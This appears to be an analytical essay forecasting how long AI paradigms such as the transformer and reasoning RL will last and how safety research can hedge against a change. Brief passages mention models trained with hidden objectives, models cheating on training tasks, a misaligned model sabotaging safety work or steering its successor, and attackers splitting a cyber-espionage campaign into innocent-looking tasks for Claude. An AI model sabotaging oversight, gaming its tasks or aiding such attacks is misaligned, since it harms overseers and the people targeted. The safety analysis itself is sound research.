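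### From small models to current ones

The largest recurrent model in these comparisons had 7 billion parameters, and most had fewer than 3 billion. Kimi K3, by comparison, has 2.8 trillion. Most of the paired models were trained on the same text, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of architecture but may also make the models more alike than models from different developers would be.

Interpretability tools' dependence on the residual stream may matter more than their dependence on attention. Mamba and RWKV changed how information moves between tokens but kept the residual stream, where each layer adds its output to a running total. K3 changes both, since its layers no longer read a simple running total. The tuned lens assumes that later layers only add to what is already there, so K3 would be a harder test for it than Mamba was.

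Some of these tools are also of disputed value on transformers. According to Barez and colleagues, steering vectors often work less well on related tasks than on the ones researchers built them on, and they can fail without any sign. A sparse autoencoder can reproduce a model's activations accurately without capturing how the model computes them. In one 2026 experiment that the survey cites, automated investigators predicted a model's behaviour no better with tools for reading its activations than by reading its transcripts.

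## How long the paradigms lasted, and what that predicts

Researchers have adapted several interpretability methods from transformers to recurrent models, but each adaptation took new work. How often safety researchers will have to do this depends on how long paradigms last, which has varied widely across the seven cases so far.

| Paradigm | Invented | Took over | Displaced | Years in the lead | Replaced by, and main reason |
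|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machines | 1995 | 2004–2008 in language | 2012 in vision, about 2015 in language | 8–12 | Convolutional and recurrent networks, which learned their own features |
| Convolutional networks | 1980s | 2012 | 2021 | 9 | Vision transformers and hybrids, which needed less computation and shared parts with language models |
| Recurrent networks | 1997 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2018 | 2–4 | Transformers, which trained in parallel and gained more from scale |
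| RL agents trained from scratch | 2013 | 2013 | About 2019 | About 6 | Language models, which learned from text before rewards |
| Transformers | 2017 | 2017–2018 | Still leading | 8–9 so far | – |
| RLHF | 2017 | 2022 | About 2025, where a program can check answers | 2–3 (4 so far on other tasks) | Reasoning RL, whose rewards are harder to exploit |
| Reasoning RL | 2023 | 2024–2025 | Still leading | 2 so far | – |

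All five successors could use more data or computation than the approach they replaced. For example, convolutional networks learned from over a million labelled photographs, and reasoning RL could score millions of answers without a human judge. But the old approach had not always stopped improving when it was replaced. Results with hand-built features had roughly stalled by 2012, whereas convolutional networks still matched vision transformers in 2023.

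The time between a method's invention and its takeover seems to have shrunk. It was more than 20 years for convolutional networks and 17 for the LSTM, while the transformer set a translation record in the paper that introduced it. Some of this trend is an illusion, because a method invented in 2015 that takes over in 2035 can't appear in the table yet.

### Allowing for paradigms that haven't ended

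If we take the midpoint of each range and count RLHF as finished, the five finished paradigms led for 6.1 years on average. That figure is probably too low, because the longer a paradigm lasts, the less likely it is to have ended already. Suppose ten paradigms took over in 2017, and five last 3 years while the other five last 15. By 2026 only the short ones would have ended, so averaging the finished paradigms would give 3 years, even though the average for all ten is 9.

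Adding the transformer at 8.5 years and reasoning RL at 2 lowers the average to 5.9 years, but it doesn't solve the problem because it treats both paradigms as if they ended today.

A better estimate divides the total years of dominance by the number of endings. If every paradigm has the same rate λ of ending per year, the probability of seeing d endings in T years of dominance is proportional to

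λᵈ e^(−λT)

which is highest when λ = d/T. Here d is 5 and T is 41, so λ is about 0.12 and the average lifespan is 41/5 = 8.2 years. If RLHF counts as unfinished, with 4 years so far, the average rises to 10.6.

Five endings are too few for a precise estimate. A conventional 95% interval around 8.2 years runs from about 4 to 25 years, and it assumes that the endings were independent. At least two were not, because the transformer displaced both recurrent and convolutional networks.

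Approaches that contain others have mostly lasted longer, as Murmann and Frenken's account of nested technologies would predict. Deep learning has led for 14 years. Of the four model types, all but recurrent networks lasted eight years or more, while no training method has led for much more than six.

### Checking the dates against paper counts

Most of these dates come from benchmarks, so counts of papers provide a partly independent check. *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* (Hao, 2019, *MIT Technology Review*) tracked the words in every abstract in the AI section of a large public archive from 1993 to November 2018. Its findings fit the table. Mentions of neural networks increasingly outnumbered those of support vector machines and other competing methods after 2012, and mentions of reinforcement learning rose steeply in the last few years of the period.

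Hao points out that the archive held only a fraction of the field's work. The categories were also so broad that "neural networks" includes convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformers, so the count doesn't show when one replaced another. The article never mentions transformers, although they had become the dominant models for machine translation more than a year earlier.

*The Top 10 Topics in Machine Learning Revisited* (Glauner, Du and colleagues, 2017) extracted key phrases from 53,526 abstracts published between January 2007 and June 2016, giving more weight to journals and conferences with higher citation rates. "Support vector machine" ranked first and "neural network" second, well ahead of every other kind of model. This supports the view that support vector machines were a major paradigm and stayed in use after they lost the ImageNet competition.

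The ranking doesn't help date the fall of support vector machines, because the team pooled abstracts from the whole decade. The sample probably also favoured older methods, because 39,067 of the abstracts came from journals and the list of conferences left out ICLR, the main deep learning conference. The ranking also depended on how the team extracted phrases. When they counted all two- and three-word phrases, "network pretraining" came first and support vector machines were not in the top five.

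The largest count, *From inference to prediction* (Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski, 2026), covers all of science. It searched titles and abstracts for 255 techniques and found 4.9 million publications from 1990 to 2025. Mentions of convolutional networks levelled off and then declined after 2021, the year those networks lost the lead on ImageNet. Mentions of language models grew fastest after 2022.

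The striking match with 2021 may partly result from how Méndez Isla and colleagues counted papers. They measured each technique's share of the papers, and a paper that named two techniques counted half towards each. A surge of papers about language models could therefore reduce the share of convolutional networks even if researchers used those networks as much as before. They attribute the fall to transformers making convolutional networks redundant for many tasks, but the count can't show why the share fell.

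This study is better evidence of continued use than of leadership. Logistic regression, a simple classifier much older than anything in the table, was the most common technique over the whole period, at 11%. Its share has fallen since 2016, but a safety problem in logistic regression would still affect a lot of medical research.

### Estimating the time left from age

The Lindy rule estimates how much longer something will last from its age alone. Suppose we come across a paradigm at a random point in its time at the top. If its present age is t and its full lifespan will be T, the fraction t/T is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The paradigm lasts at least y more years if T is at least t + y, which means that t/T is at most t/(t + y). So

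P(at least y more years) = t/(t + y)

A paradigm that has lasted 9 years has a 9/12, or 75%, chance of lasting at least 3 more, and a 9/18, or 50%, chance of lasting at least 9 more. In general, the median time left equals the paradigm's current age.

By the same formula, a paradigm of age t has a chance q of ending within the next tq/(1 − q) years. At age 9, it has a 25% chance of ending within 3 years, 75% within 27 and 90% within 81. The distribution's tail is so long that the average time left is infinite, so only medians and percentiles are useful.

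| Approach | Age in 2026 | Chance of 3 more years | 5 more years | 10 more years | Median end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | 14 | 82% | 74% | 58% | 2040 |
| Transformer | 9 | 75% | 64% | 47% | 2035 |
| Reasoning RL | 2 | 40% | 29% | 17% | 2028 |

The rule gives the transformer about a 99% chance of still leading on January 1, 2027, when the public wager on it ends.

Some safety work depends on two of these approaches. Monitoring a model's chain of thought relies on transformers having to write out long reasoning, and on a training method that leaves the text readable. If the two approaches end independently, the chance that both last three more years is 0.75 × 0.40, or 30%. The chance that monitoring still works then could be higher, since a new training method could also leave the text readable.

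### Would a new paradigm delay progress?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander uses the rule to answer people who see no urgency in AI risk. They argue that language models can't become general AI, so it needs a new paradigm and must be far off. Alexander replies that the wait depends on how big a change they mean. For a change as big as the transformer, he gives a median wait of nine years, with a 25% chance of three years or less. For a change as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median is sixteen years, with a 25% chance of about five years or less.

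He also doubts the change would slow progress. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but developers spent most of that time building larger systems, which now exist. If language models stopped improving with scale, laboratories would spend a few months trying the alternatives already available and then carry on.

The arrival of reasoning RL supports this. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 predicted text about equally well after pre-training, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capabilities and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from RL. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* finds faster progress from about the time reasoning models appeared, though one of its four measures showed no acceleration. That measure allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions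 that recent RL training hasn't focused on. Developers also began using more computation to run models in the same months, so the new training method doesn't explain all of the faster progress.

But reasoning RL started from transformers that developers had already trained. A new architecture usually needs training from scratch, and MiniMax found that even switching a partly trained model to short attention windows harmed its results. The switch to transformers is a closer precedent for an architectural change, and it caused no visible delay. However, transformers could use the same graphics processors as their predecessor, and a successor to deep learning might not be able to.

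Alexander calls the Lindy estimate a "useful upper bound" because the number of researchers is growing. But he also claims that laboratories won't risk a new paradigm while the old one still improves with scale, which fits badly with an upper bound. If he is right about the laboratories, how much longer transformers last depends on how long scaling works, and they could easily last beyond 2035. This would hardly damage his argument about AI risk, since continued scaling might produce general AI anyway. It would matter a lot to safety researchers, because their transformer tools would stay useful.

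### Does the record fit the rule?

The Lindy rule assumes that we know only a paradigm's age and that we are observing it at a random moment in its lifetime. People are more likely to ask how long an approach will last once it is famous or has serious rivals, and either could be a clue to how much time it has left.

The seven cases allow a rough test of the rule, under which a paradigm that has led for two years has a 25% chance of reaching eight. All seven reached about two years, but reasoning RL is too recent to count. Three of the other six reached eight years (support vector machines, convolutional networks and transformers). If each of the six had a 25% chance, three or more would reach eight years about 17% of the time. The fit is poor, but not poor enough to reject the rule.

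A constant displacement rate of 12% a year fits the past cases better than the Lindy rule does, giving a paradigm that has led for two years a 48% chance of reaching eight. Some of that better fit is to be expected, because the rate comes from the same cases. The transformer's chance of losing its lead in the next year is similar under both methods, at 10% by the Lindy rule and 11% at the constant rate. For reasoning RL, the chances are 33% and 11%. Its two years in the lead may be less informative about its prospects than the Lindy rule implies.

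The choice of starting date also matters more for a young paradigm. Reasoning RL's chance of lasting three more years is 53% if we count from OpenAI's first convincing results in mid-2023, and 39% if we count from DeepSeek's recipe of January 2025. For deep learning, moving the start from 2012 to 2010 changes the figure by only two percentage points.

Changing the level has a much larger effect. Kimi K3 is a neural network, an approach that has led for 14 years, and by most accounts a transformer, which has led for nine. It also uses a particular mix of recurrent and full-attention layers, and Moonshot changed that mix after little more than three months. A forecast is useful to a safety researcher only if it concerns the level their research depends on.

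### Domingos's forecast

Hao ended the 2019 article by describing how the leading approach had changed roughly every decade. Neural networks led in the late 1950s and 1960s, symbolic approaches in the 1970s, knowledge-based systems in the 1980s, Bayesian networks in the 1990s, support vector machines in the 2000s, and neural networks again in the 2010s. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, expected another change in the 2020s, so the era of deep learning might soon end.

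Seven years into the decade, neural networks lead in language, vision and games, and no rival is close. The forecast has three years left, but the field would have to change extraordinarily fast for it to come true.

The pattern was weaker than it looked. In Hao's data, several methods competed steadily through the 1990s and 2000s without any one of them taking over. The list also mixed specific methods with broader approaches, since support vector machines and Bayesian networks are kinds of machine learning, while knowledge-based systems are an alternative to it. The forecast would have been a good one for architectures, because convolutional networks were the leading approach in vision when Domingos made the forecast and lost that place two years later.

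The Lindy rule would have given a more cautious forecast. In January 2019 deep learning had led for about 6.3 years, so the rule gave it a 44% chance of lasting until December 2026. One outcome isn't enough to judge whether 44% was a good estimate, but the rule was a better guide than a fixed term of ten years.

### What keeps a paradigm in place

Specialised hardware gives deep learning some protection, as Dotan and Milli argued, but it gives any particular architecture much less. Graphics processors are fast mainly because they multiply large tables of numbers in parallel, and convolutional networks, transformers and Kimi K3's recurrent layers all consist largely of such multiplications. The LSTM lost its lead to architectures that ran on the same hardware.

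Hardware influences which successors have a chance. For example, recurrence returned to large models only after researchers found versions that the available processors could train efficiently.

Software can also delay a change, though perhaps not for long. In October 2025, MiniMax gave immature software as one reason for keeping full attention. Nine months later, LMSYS had software ready for Kimi K3 on the day it was released, even though the model broke many assumptions.

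Past spending is a subtler obstacle. A company's trained model remains valuable, even though the money spent on training it is gone and shouldn't affect what the company does next. A new training method can build on that model, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro, but a new architecture usually can't. This may help explain why training methods haven't lasted as long as architectures.

Progress within a paradigm also gives developers less reason to leave it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's public data and each year's public model design, from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, and better designs and training settings cut it by a factor of 3.7. Developers could therefore make large gains without a new architecture. The experiment may understate what architecture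 contributes, because its largest runs used only 10¹⁹ operations and the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale.

### More researchers and automated research

If research effort is growing quickly, it may be better to measure a paradigm's age by total effort than by years. Suppose effort doubles every two years and the Lindy rule applies to total effort. The transformer's median remaining work then equals all the work done since 2017, which the field would complete in just under two years instead of nine. If effort doubled every five years, it would take about four years.

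There is little historical evidence for such a sharp acceleration. The number of researchers grew enormously after 2000, yet convolutional networks and transformers each led for about as long as support vector machines had. Alexander suggests that growth in the field usually offsets the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, which would keep the intervals roughly constant. Much of the extra effort also goes into improving the current paradigm.

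AI systems that do research could change this balance. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, which evaluates advanced AI, worked from inside the company and estimated that Anthropic's research had sped up over the past year and that AI caused 80% of the increase. Outsiders can't check this estimate well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

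Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. One model he uses makes progress proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

If AI doubles research labour but computing power stays the same, progress becomes 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. The pace of progress doubles only if computing power doubles as well, because finding out which ideas work still requires experiments, however many ideas AI supplies.

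An anonymous researcher gives a different explanation in a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared, and Anthropic had a similar doubling in late 2025. If each company sped up only once, Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reasoning RL later. On this reading, a change of paradigm sped up progress, and automated research contributed little.

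Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that extra research labour has roughly doubled the speed so far without a shortage of computing power. He thinks a shortage could still come later. It would particularly hinder new architectures, since many ideas help only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a new design that improves efficiency by 1.1 times in a small run but by 4 times in a run 100,000 times larger. Automated researchers who tested thousands of designs in small runs might discard that one.

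Davidson concludes that this is only a small drag on AI progress, because companies probably measure their gains every few months, and computing budgets grow only modestly in that time. It could still slow the turnover of paradigms, because a small test can show that an improvement to an existing model works, while a successor to the transformer may need a very expensive one.

### What OpenAI's loss record adds

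In November 2026 OpenAI released a rare record of progress inside a leading laboratory. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, reports how well the company's base models, before any RL, predict text they haven't seen. The measure is log-perplexity:

−(average of ln p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.6, its log-perplexity is (0.69 + 1.61 + 0.51)/3, or 0.94. Lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and the latest models are below 0.8.

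*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's scores, leaving out one internal model. The score fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A drop of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the old rate and less than eight months at the new one.

Automated research is one possible cause of the bend in the curve, but a backlog of human work is a more ordinary one. In *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong user points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pre-training for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact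 of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that the test set is small.

Progress can speed up without paradigms being replaced more often. Pachocki argues that modern AI mostly draws on one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. If that process is the paradigm, the record shows it getting stronger. Better architecture, better data or more computation could have contributed to the fall in loss, and the scores don't show how much each contributed.

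A plateau in the record can also be misleading. Mowshowitz observes that the scores hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while reasoning RL and other later training produced nearly all of OpenAI's gains. Pre-training was improving faster than at any earlier point in the record within months of late 2025, when someone who had seen only those scores might well have concluded that it was finished. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, had disputed the supposed plateau the year before and expects large laboratories to keep investing in pre-training.

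Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss doesn't depend on the RL stage. It therefore can't show whether reasoning RL is losing ground. Better pre-training has not displaced RL, since leading developers still use both, but it may already have ended the period in which RL supplied most of the gains.

Pachocki thinks many fundamental advances in pre-training could come in quick succession, as soon as 2027. Advances that improve prediction within the transformer would extend its lead, but a new architecture could end it. The forecast is therefore a good reason to expect change soon, but it is little help in predicting whether the transformer, now at nine years, will last ten or twenty.

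## How safety research can hedge against a change of paradigm

The transformer might stay dominant for one more year or for twenty, and safety researchers have to choose projects without knowing which. Their choice depends on how similar the AI that turns out to be dangerous will be to today's, and on how much of their work would still be useful if it is very different. People who have thought about this for years disagree about both questions.

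### Working on the systems that exist

Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that alignment research should focus on what he called prosaic AGI, meaning general AI that developers build from known techniques, without new insight into how intelligence works. He put the chance of this at more than 10%, which he considered enough to justify the focus. If general AI came soon, it would more likely be prosaic, and he guessed that an hour of alignment work was perhaps ten times as valuable if AI came within 15 years as if it came later. Strong evidence that nobody could align such systems would also be useful, because it would give developers a reason to coordinate or choose another approach before they built one.

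Christiano also answered people who would rather wait until they know what advanced AI will look like. Suppose each possible design needs a completely different approach to alignment, and the likeliest design has probability p. Someone who works on that design now has a chance p of being right. Knowing the design in advance would raise that chance to 1, so waiting makes an hour of work at most 1/p times as productive. If the candidates have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the factor is 2, which is a small gain compared with the years of research lost by waiting. This is an average, so a researcher who picks the wrong design may produce nothing useful. It also applies only to one extra hour of work, and a whole field would do better to spread its researchers over several designs.

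Google DeepMind openly makes a similar bet. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the current paradigm will remain the main route to more capable AI for the foreseeable future. It defines that paradigm very broadly, as scaling up computation and data, using learning and search to turn these into abilities, and finding more efficient algorithms. The paper says powerful AI could arrive by 2030, so it favors an "anytime" approach, using methods that developers could quickly add to their existing training process. Methods with stronger theoretical guarantees might not be ready by then.

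They expect the paradigm to last because it has a strong record, it already has most of the researchers and money, investors have little incentive to fund rivals while it keeps improving, and no rival is mature. They also consider what would happen if they were wrong. If progress stalled, much of their research would lose its relevance, but most of the danger would also go away. If a new paradigm took over, the danger would remain but many of their plans would no longer fit, and they would have to reconsider the whole approach.

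*Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 safety researchers between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven expected the first human-level AI to be much like the LLMs of the time, and four expected something quite different. Two of the seven would have concentrated on LLMs however unlikely they thought this was, because nobody can study a system that doesn't exist yet. An immediate danger should also be dealt with before a more distant one, even if the distant one is more likely to cause harm.

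Daniel Filan, one of the four, pointed out that many people had once expected general AI to look like AlphaGo. The safety work of that period supports both sides, because researchers who studied game-playing agents named several problems that later appeared in LLMs, but by then most of their solutions were of little use.

### Looking for what will carry over

Gauthier concluded in a 2018 essay that researchers should value present-day technical work according to how confident they are in the paradigm behind it. If an assumption might fail, they should check that their problem would still matter without it and that their solution would work either way. Gauthier accepted that the most philosophical safety research would survive a change of paradigm, but doubted that technical work on current systems would. Gauthier left open what diversifying would mean in practice.

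John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, suggested in early 2022 that researchers look for principles that will still hold in the next paradigm (*Look For Principles Which Will Carry Over To The Next Paradigm*). His example is a theorem Emmy Noether published in 1918, which shows that every symmetry in the laws of physics implies a conserved quantity. Energy, for instance, is conserved because the laws stay the same over time. Noether's proof covered only classical physics, but the principle also holds in quantum mechanics.

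Wentworth applies this to his own research on abstraction, which studies how a summary can leave out most details and still answer the questions people care about. He uses probability and information theory, although he knows they can't cover every case. In one result, information passed over a long enough distance is either lost completely or preserved almost perfectly. He expects some version of this result to survive even if later theories define "information" and "distance" differently.

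He doesn't try to jump straight to the next paradigm, because there are too many candidates. Principles from the old paradigm narrow the search, as those of electrodynamics did when Einstein developed special relativity. His main advice for recognising a lasting principle is to ask whether it would survive a change of paradigm, and to look for simplicity and generality. This isn't much of a method, but asking the question takes almost no effort.

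Wentworth also expected the next paradigm in less than five years. Almost five years later, the forecast looks right for training methods but wrong so far for architectures. RLHF and then reasoning RL became dominant in that time, but the transformer is still the leading architecture. Researchers who studied how chatbots behave had to adjust twice, while those who studied attention heads could continue their work, at least until hybrids such as Kimi K3 replaced most of those heads.

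His main cautionary example was Chris Olah's team, which had moved from image networks to transformers and, in his view, restarted from "roughly square zero". He was right about the catalogue of neurons and many of the tools, but the concepts of "features" and "superposition" proved useful again. He advised such teams to look, at a minimum, for tools that work on both convolutional networks and transformers.

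### If the dangerous AI is not a language model

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, expects a much larger change than the one from recurrent networks to transformers. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he describes a "brain-like AGI" that would learn by reinforcement and plan ahead. It would be closer to MuZero than to an LLM. MuZero is a DeepMind program that learns how a game works and uses that knowledge to plan its moves.

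Byrnes argues that LLMs behave well mainly because they imitate people. Pre-training teaches a model to write text like the text it has seen, so it picks up human kindness and honesty along with human knowledge. To illustrate how much pre-training contributes, he uses made-up probabilities that a model will write a correct proof of a difficult theorem: 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after pre-training, 1% after RLHF and 30% after reasoning RL. On a logarithmic scale, pre-training accounts for about 95% of that improvement.

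A brain-like system wouldn't imitate people in this sense. If it saw a man queue for ice cream, it would learn that queuing gets you ice cream, but it wouldn't share his wishes or care about him. Its goals would come from a reward function that programmers would have to write, and Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows how to write a safe one. RLHF selects the better habits from those a model already has, so he doesn't expect it to help with a system that never picked up good habits from people.

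He also expects misspecified rewards to become as serious a problem as they once were. If he is right, some research on game-playing agents could become more useful than research on chatbots.

Byrnes's forecast also shows a weakness in DeepMind's broad definition. A brain-like system would use both learning and search, so the assumption could hold as written while DeepMind's oversight methods failed. The plan separately limits its scope to foundation models trained by gradient descent, and Byrnes expects that narrower condition to fail.

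In a February 2026 interview with the podcast host Liron Shapira, Byrnes said he no longer predicts that LLMs will "plateau", because a limited system can keep improving, as chess programs do at chess. He still expects LLMs to remain weaker than human brains in some respects, especially on tasks unlike anything in their training data. He doesn't discourage others from working on LLM safety, and sees LLMs as another danger that somebody should deal with, like pandemics or nuclear war.

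### What could transfer directly

In 2026 a researcher planning to work on LLM alignment asked on the Alignment Forum whether that work would still help if the first AI able to seize power were not an LLM. The researcher defined an LLM as any system that developers pre-train on a large body of data and then fine-tune or train with RL, using gradient steps throughout. This definition includes Kimi K3 and most text diffusion models. Alternatives to LLMs include systems that learn mainly by updating a memory bank, systems that rely heavily on symbolic programs, and agents that learn to pursue goals before they know much about the world. The researcher assumed that the new system would be at least as capable as current LLMs but not vastly superhuman, and that people could train it to do specific things.

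Direct transfer means reusing the same method on the new system. Behavioural tests transfer most easily because they need only inputs and outputs, and programs that run them automatically should transfer too.

After a change of paradigm, researchers could also repeat many experiments that use deliberately flawed models. In one design, a team trains a model to have a hidden objective and other teams try to discover it. In another, researchers let a model cheat on its training tasks and watch whether it starts to misbehave elsewhere. The results for LLMs might not hold for the new system, but much of the work is thinking of a good experiment, and coding assistants could do much of the rest.

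The analysis gives cautious grounds for hope that interpretability research will transfer to a new paradigm. Methods such as sparse autoencoders look for the few components that are active at a given moment. Any general system should need only a little of its knowledge for each task, so this approach might suit systems very unlike transformers. If different systems also learn similar representations, researchers could use an LLM to help translate an unfamiliar system's activations into English, though the matching experiments found mixed evidence of such similarity. The analysis gives no principled reason to expect steering vectors to transfer, although Paulo and colleagues had already made them work on two recurrent architectures. Chain-of-thought research is the clearest exception to this hope, because it only works on systems that write out their reasoning.

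A method can run on a new system and still give misleading results, because the system may generalise differently. For example, a questionnaire that reliably detects sycophantic LLMs might predict nothing about another kind of AI. Flaws that researchers deliberately train into the new system might also differ more from naturally arising flaws than they do in LLMs.

Byrnes's argument suggests how this could happen. Kind answers from an LLM are some evidence that it will act kindly in other situations, because it imitates people, and most people who write kindly aren't hiding a plot. In a system that doesn't imitate anyone, the same answers might only be a means to some other goal. Researchers could still run the test, but they could no longer draw the same conclusion from a good score.

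*Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* (2025) points out that developers can also lose safety by combining models into larger systems. In a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic reported, the attackers split the operation into small tasks that looked innocent, and Claude carried them out without being given the full context. A group of models could therefore cause harm even if each one passed its own safety tests and the architecture stayed the same.

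How much safety research transfers also depends on what the new system has in common with LLMs. Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, compares AI methods to an evolutionary tree, in which today's chatbots have a recent common ancestor and all neural networks a distant one. He expects general AI to use neural networks and probably deep learning. That makes it unlikely that safety research would have to start over, but current methods may still not transfer. Byrnes's brain-like system would also be a form of machine learning, yet he expects most LLM alignment methods to fail on it.

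### Language models that help to build their successors

Safety research on LLMs could also help indirectly, even if the next system has nothing in common with an LLM. Language models will probably do some of the research that leads to that system, so their alignment will affect how safe it is. A badly misaligned model might sabotage safety work or steer its successor towards its own goals. The Alignment Forum analysis adds that, besides avoiding such behavior, the models would have to do their best on problems where nobody can easily check the answer, and admit when they had failed. However, a more cooperative model is also more useful to people who want to build the new system quickly.

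In an online exchange with critics, Wentworth warned against relying on AI systems to do all the alignment research. He expects much of their work would be "slop", which looks fine in a quick review but isn't. He also considers it obvious that at least one change of paradigm will come between current AI and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Research that holds for today's systems but fails on the next paradigm would be especially hard to recognise as slop. He concludes that people need to understand for themselves what will generalise before they can judge whether an AI understands it.

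One critic replied that AI might be able to replace human researchers before any new paradigm arrives. People could then decide whether to trust the AI by examining its general judgement instead of verifying each piece of its alignment research. The critic asked whether handing the work to another group of humans, or to aliens, would necessarily be fatal. Wentworth answered that it would depend on the details with humans but would be fatal with aliens. People would have to solve most of the problem they wanted help with just to know that the aliens' research was sound and that whatever the aliens built, and whatever those creations built in turn, would stay aligned.

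The critic, who took the more optimistic side of the exchange, thought that careful use of current methods might bring the risk of handing over to superintelligence down to about 25%, and possibly well below that.

Much of their disagreement is about whether you can trust a researcher whose work you can't check. A good record on checkable tasks is some evidence, but a model that is excellent at proofs and programs might still be poor at anticipating new kinds of failure. Indirect transfer therefore looks most promising where people can verify the results, but new paradigms may need a lot of work that people can't verify.

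Byrnes has further objections to using AI systems to supervise stronger ones. He more or less trusts current LLMs but doubts they are capable enough, and he doesn't know how to make even a weak brain-like system trustworthy. A weaker supervisor would also have to learn the stronger system's new ideas to follow what it was doing, and those ideas might change the supervisor's own goals. Spot checks would be difficult too. If a system has spent six months building a company and learning as it went, a supervisor that looks at only one decision would lack the background to judge it.

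The last objection applies to any AI that keeps learning during use, including an LLM with that ability. The others depend more on Byrnes's view of how limited LLMs are and how different their successors will be.

### A rule for comparing agendas

A simple formula makes these disagreements easier to compare. Suppose a project is worth 1 if the approach it studies is still in use when people need the results. Let s be the chance of that, and let t be the share of the value that transfers if the approach has gone. Then

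value kept = s + (1 − s)t

For example, a project with s = 0.5 and t = 0.4 keeps 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 of its value on average.

Shah and colleagues rely mainly on a high s. Christiano was willing to accept a low s, partly because he expected a high t. Wentworth expects s to be low and looks for work with a high t. Byrnes thinks both numbers are low for most LLM alignment research, at least for the AI that worries him most.

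If people need the results in three years, the Lindy rule gives s = 0.75 for research on a transformer's internal features and circuits, which needs the transformer to last, and s = 0.30 for research on monitoring chains of thought, which needs both the transformer and reasoning RL to last. Suppose t is 0.4 for research on internals. That would be right if there were an 80% chance that the successor is another deep network, in which half the research's value survives, and a 20% chance that none of it does. Suppose t is only 0.1 for monitoring, because a monitor is useless without text to read.

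The values of t are invented, as are the values of s in the last two rows, so the table only illustrates the method.

| Assumptions | Transformer internals | Chains of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Results needed in three years | 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.85 | 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.1 = 0.37 |
| Results needed in one year | 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.4 = 0.94 | 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.1 = 0.64 |
| Three years, and readable reasoning probably outlasts reasoning RL | 0.85 | 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.73 |
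| The same, but hybrids that still write out their reasoning probably replace ordinary transformers | 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.4 = 0.58 | 0.73 |

Research on internals keeps more of its value than monitoring does in the first three rows, but monitoring keeps more in the last. The ranking changes because a tool that reads attention patterns can fail on a hybrid that still writes its reasoning in plain English. The research's value depends on whether the hybrid has the feature that the research needs, not on whether it counts as a transformer.

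The rule gives the share of a project's value that survives, so we still have to multiply that share by the project's value if nothing changed. In the first row, monitoring is the better choice if its results would be more than 2.3 times as valuable as results on internals. Someone who thinks monitors are the best way to catch misbehaving agents over the next few years could reasonably believe they would be.

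The rule also treats s and t as separate, but the changes most likely to end a paradigm completely may also be those after which the least work transfers. And t should include indirect transfer, which is even harder to estimate.

### Cheap hedges

The easiest precaution is to state what a method depends on. A paper could say, for example, that its tool needs separate attention weights for every pair of tokens, or a residual stream that simply adds up each layer's output. Anyone working on Kimi K3 could then see where the tool might fail. Shah and colleagues set a good example by stating their main assumption and promising to revise the plan if that assumption proves wrong. But such a statement is most useful when it names a condition specific enough that readers can tell when it no longer holds.

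Testing on a second architecture takes extra effort, and the formula gives a rough estimate of how much is worthwhile. Suppose that finding and fixing what breaks on the second architecture raises t by 0.2. In the first row of the table, research on internals would then keep 0.90 of its value instead of 0.85, so the extra work is worthwhile if it takes less than about 6% of the project's effort. In the last row, where the approach is more precarious, the value rises from 0.58 to 0.72, which justifies up to 19% of the effort.

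The second architecture used to test a safety method should lack whatever the method depends on. Mamba has a residual stream but no attention, so it is a good test for a tool that analyzes attention but a weak one for a tool that analyzes the residual stream.

Behavioural evaluations can last a long time if their designers keep them independent of the model's internals. Çağatan and Zhao could still use the 2017 gridworlds nine years later, on language models that read them as text. But one model did well on the off-switch test only by accident. The main work therefore comes after a change of paradigm, when researchers have to check again that a good score predicts good behaviour. Researchers also learn little from these evaluations about why a system misbehaves.

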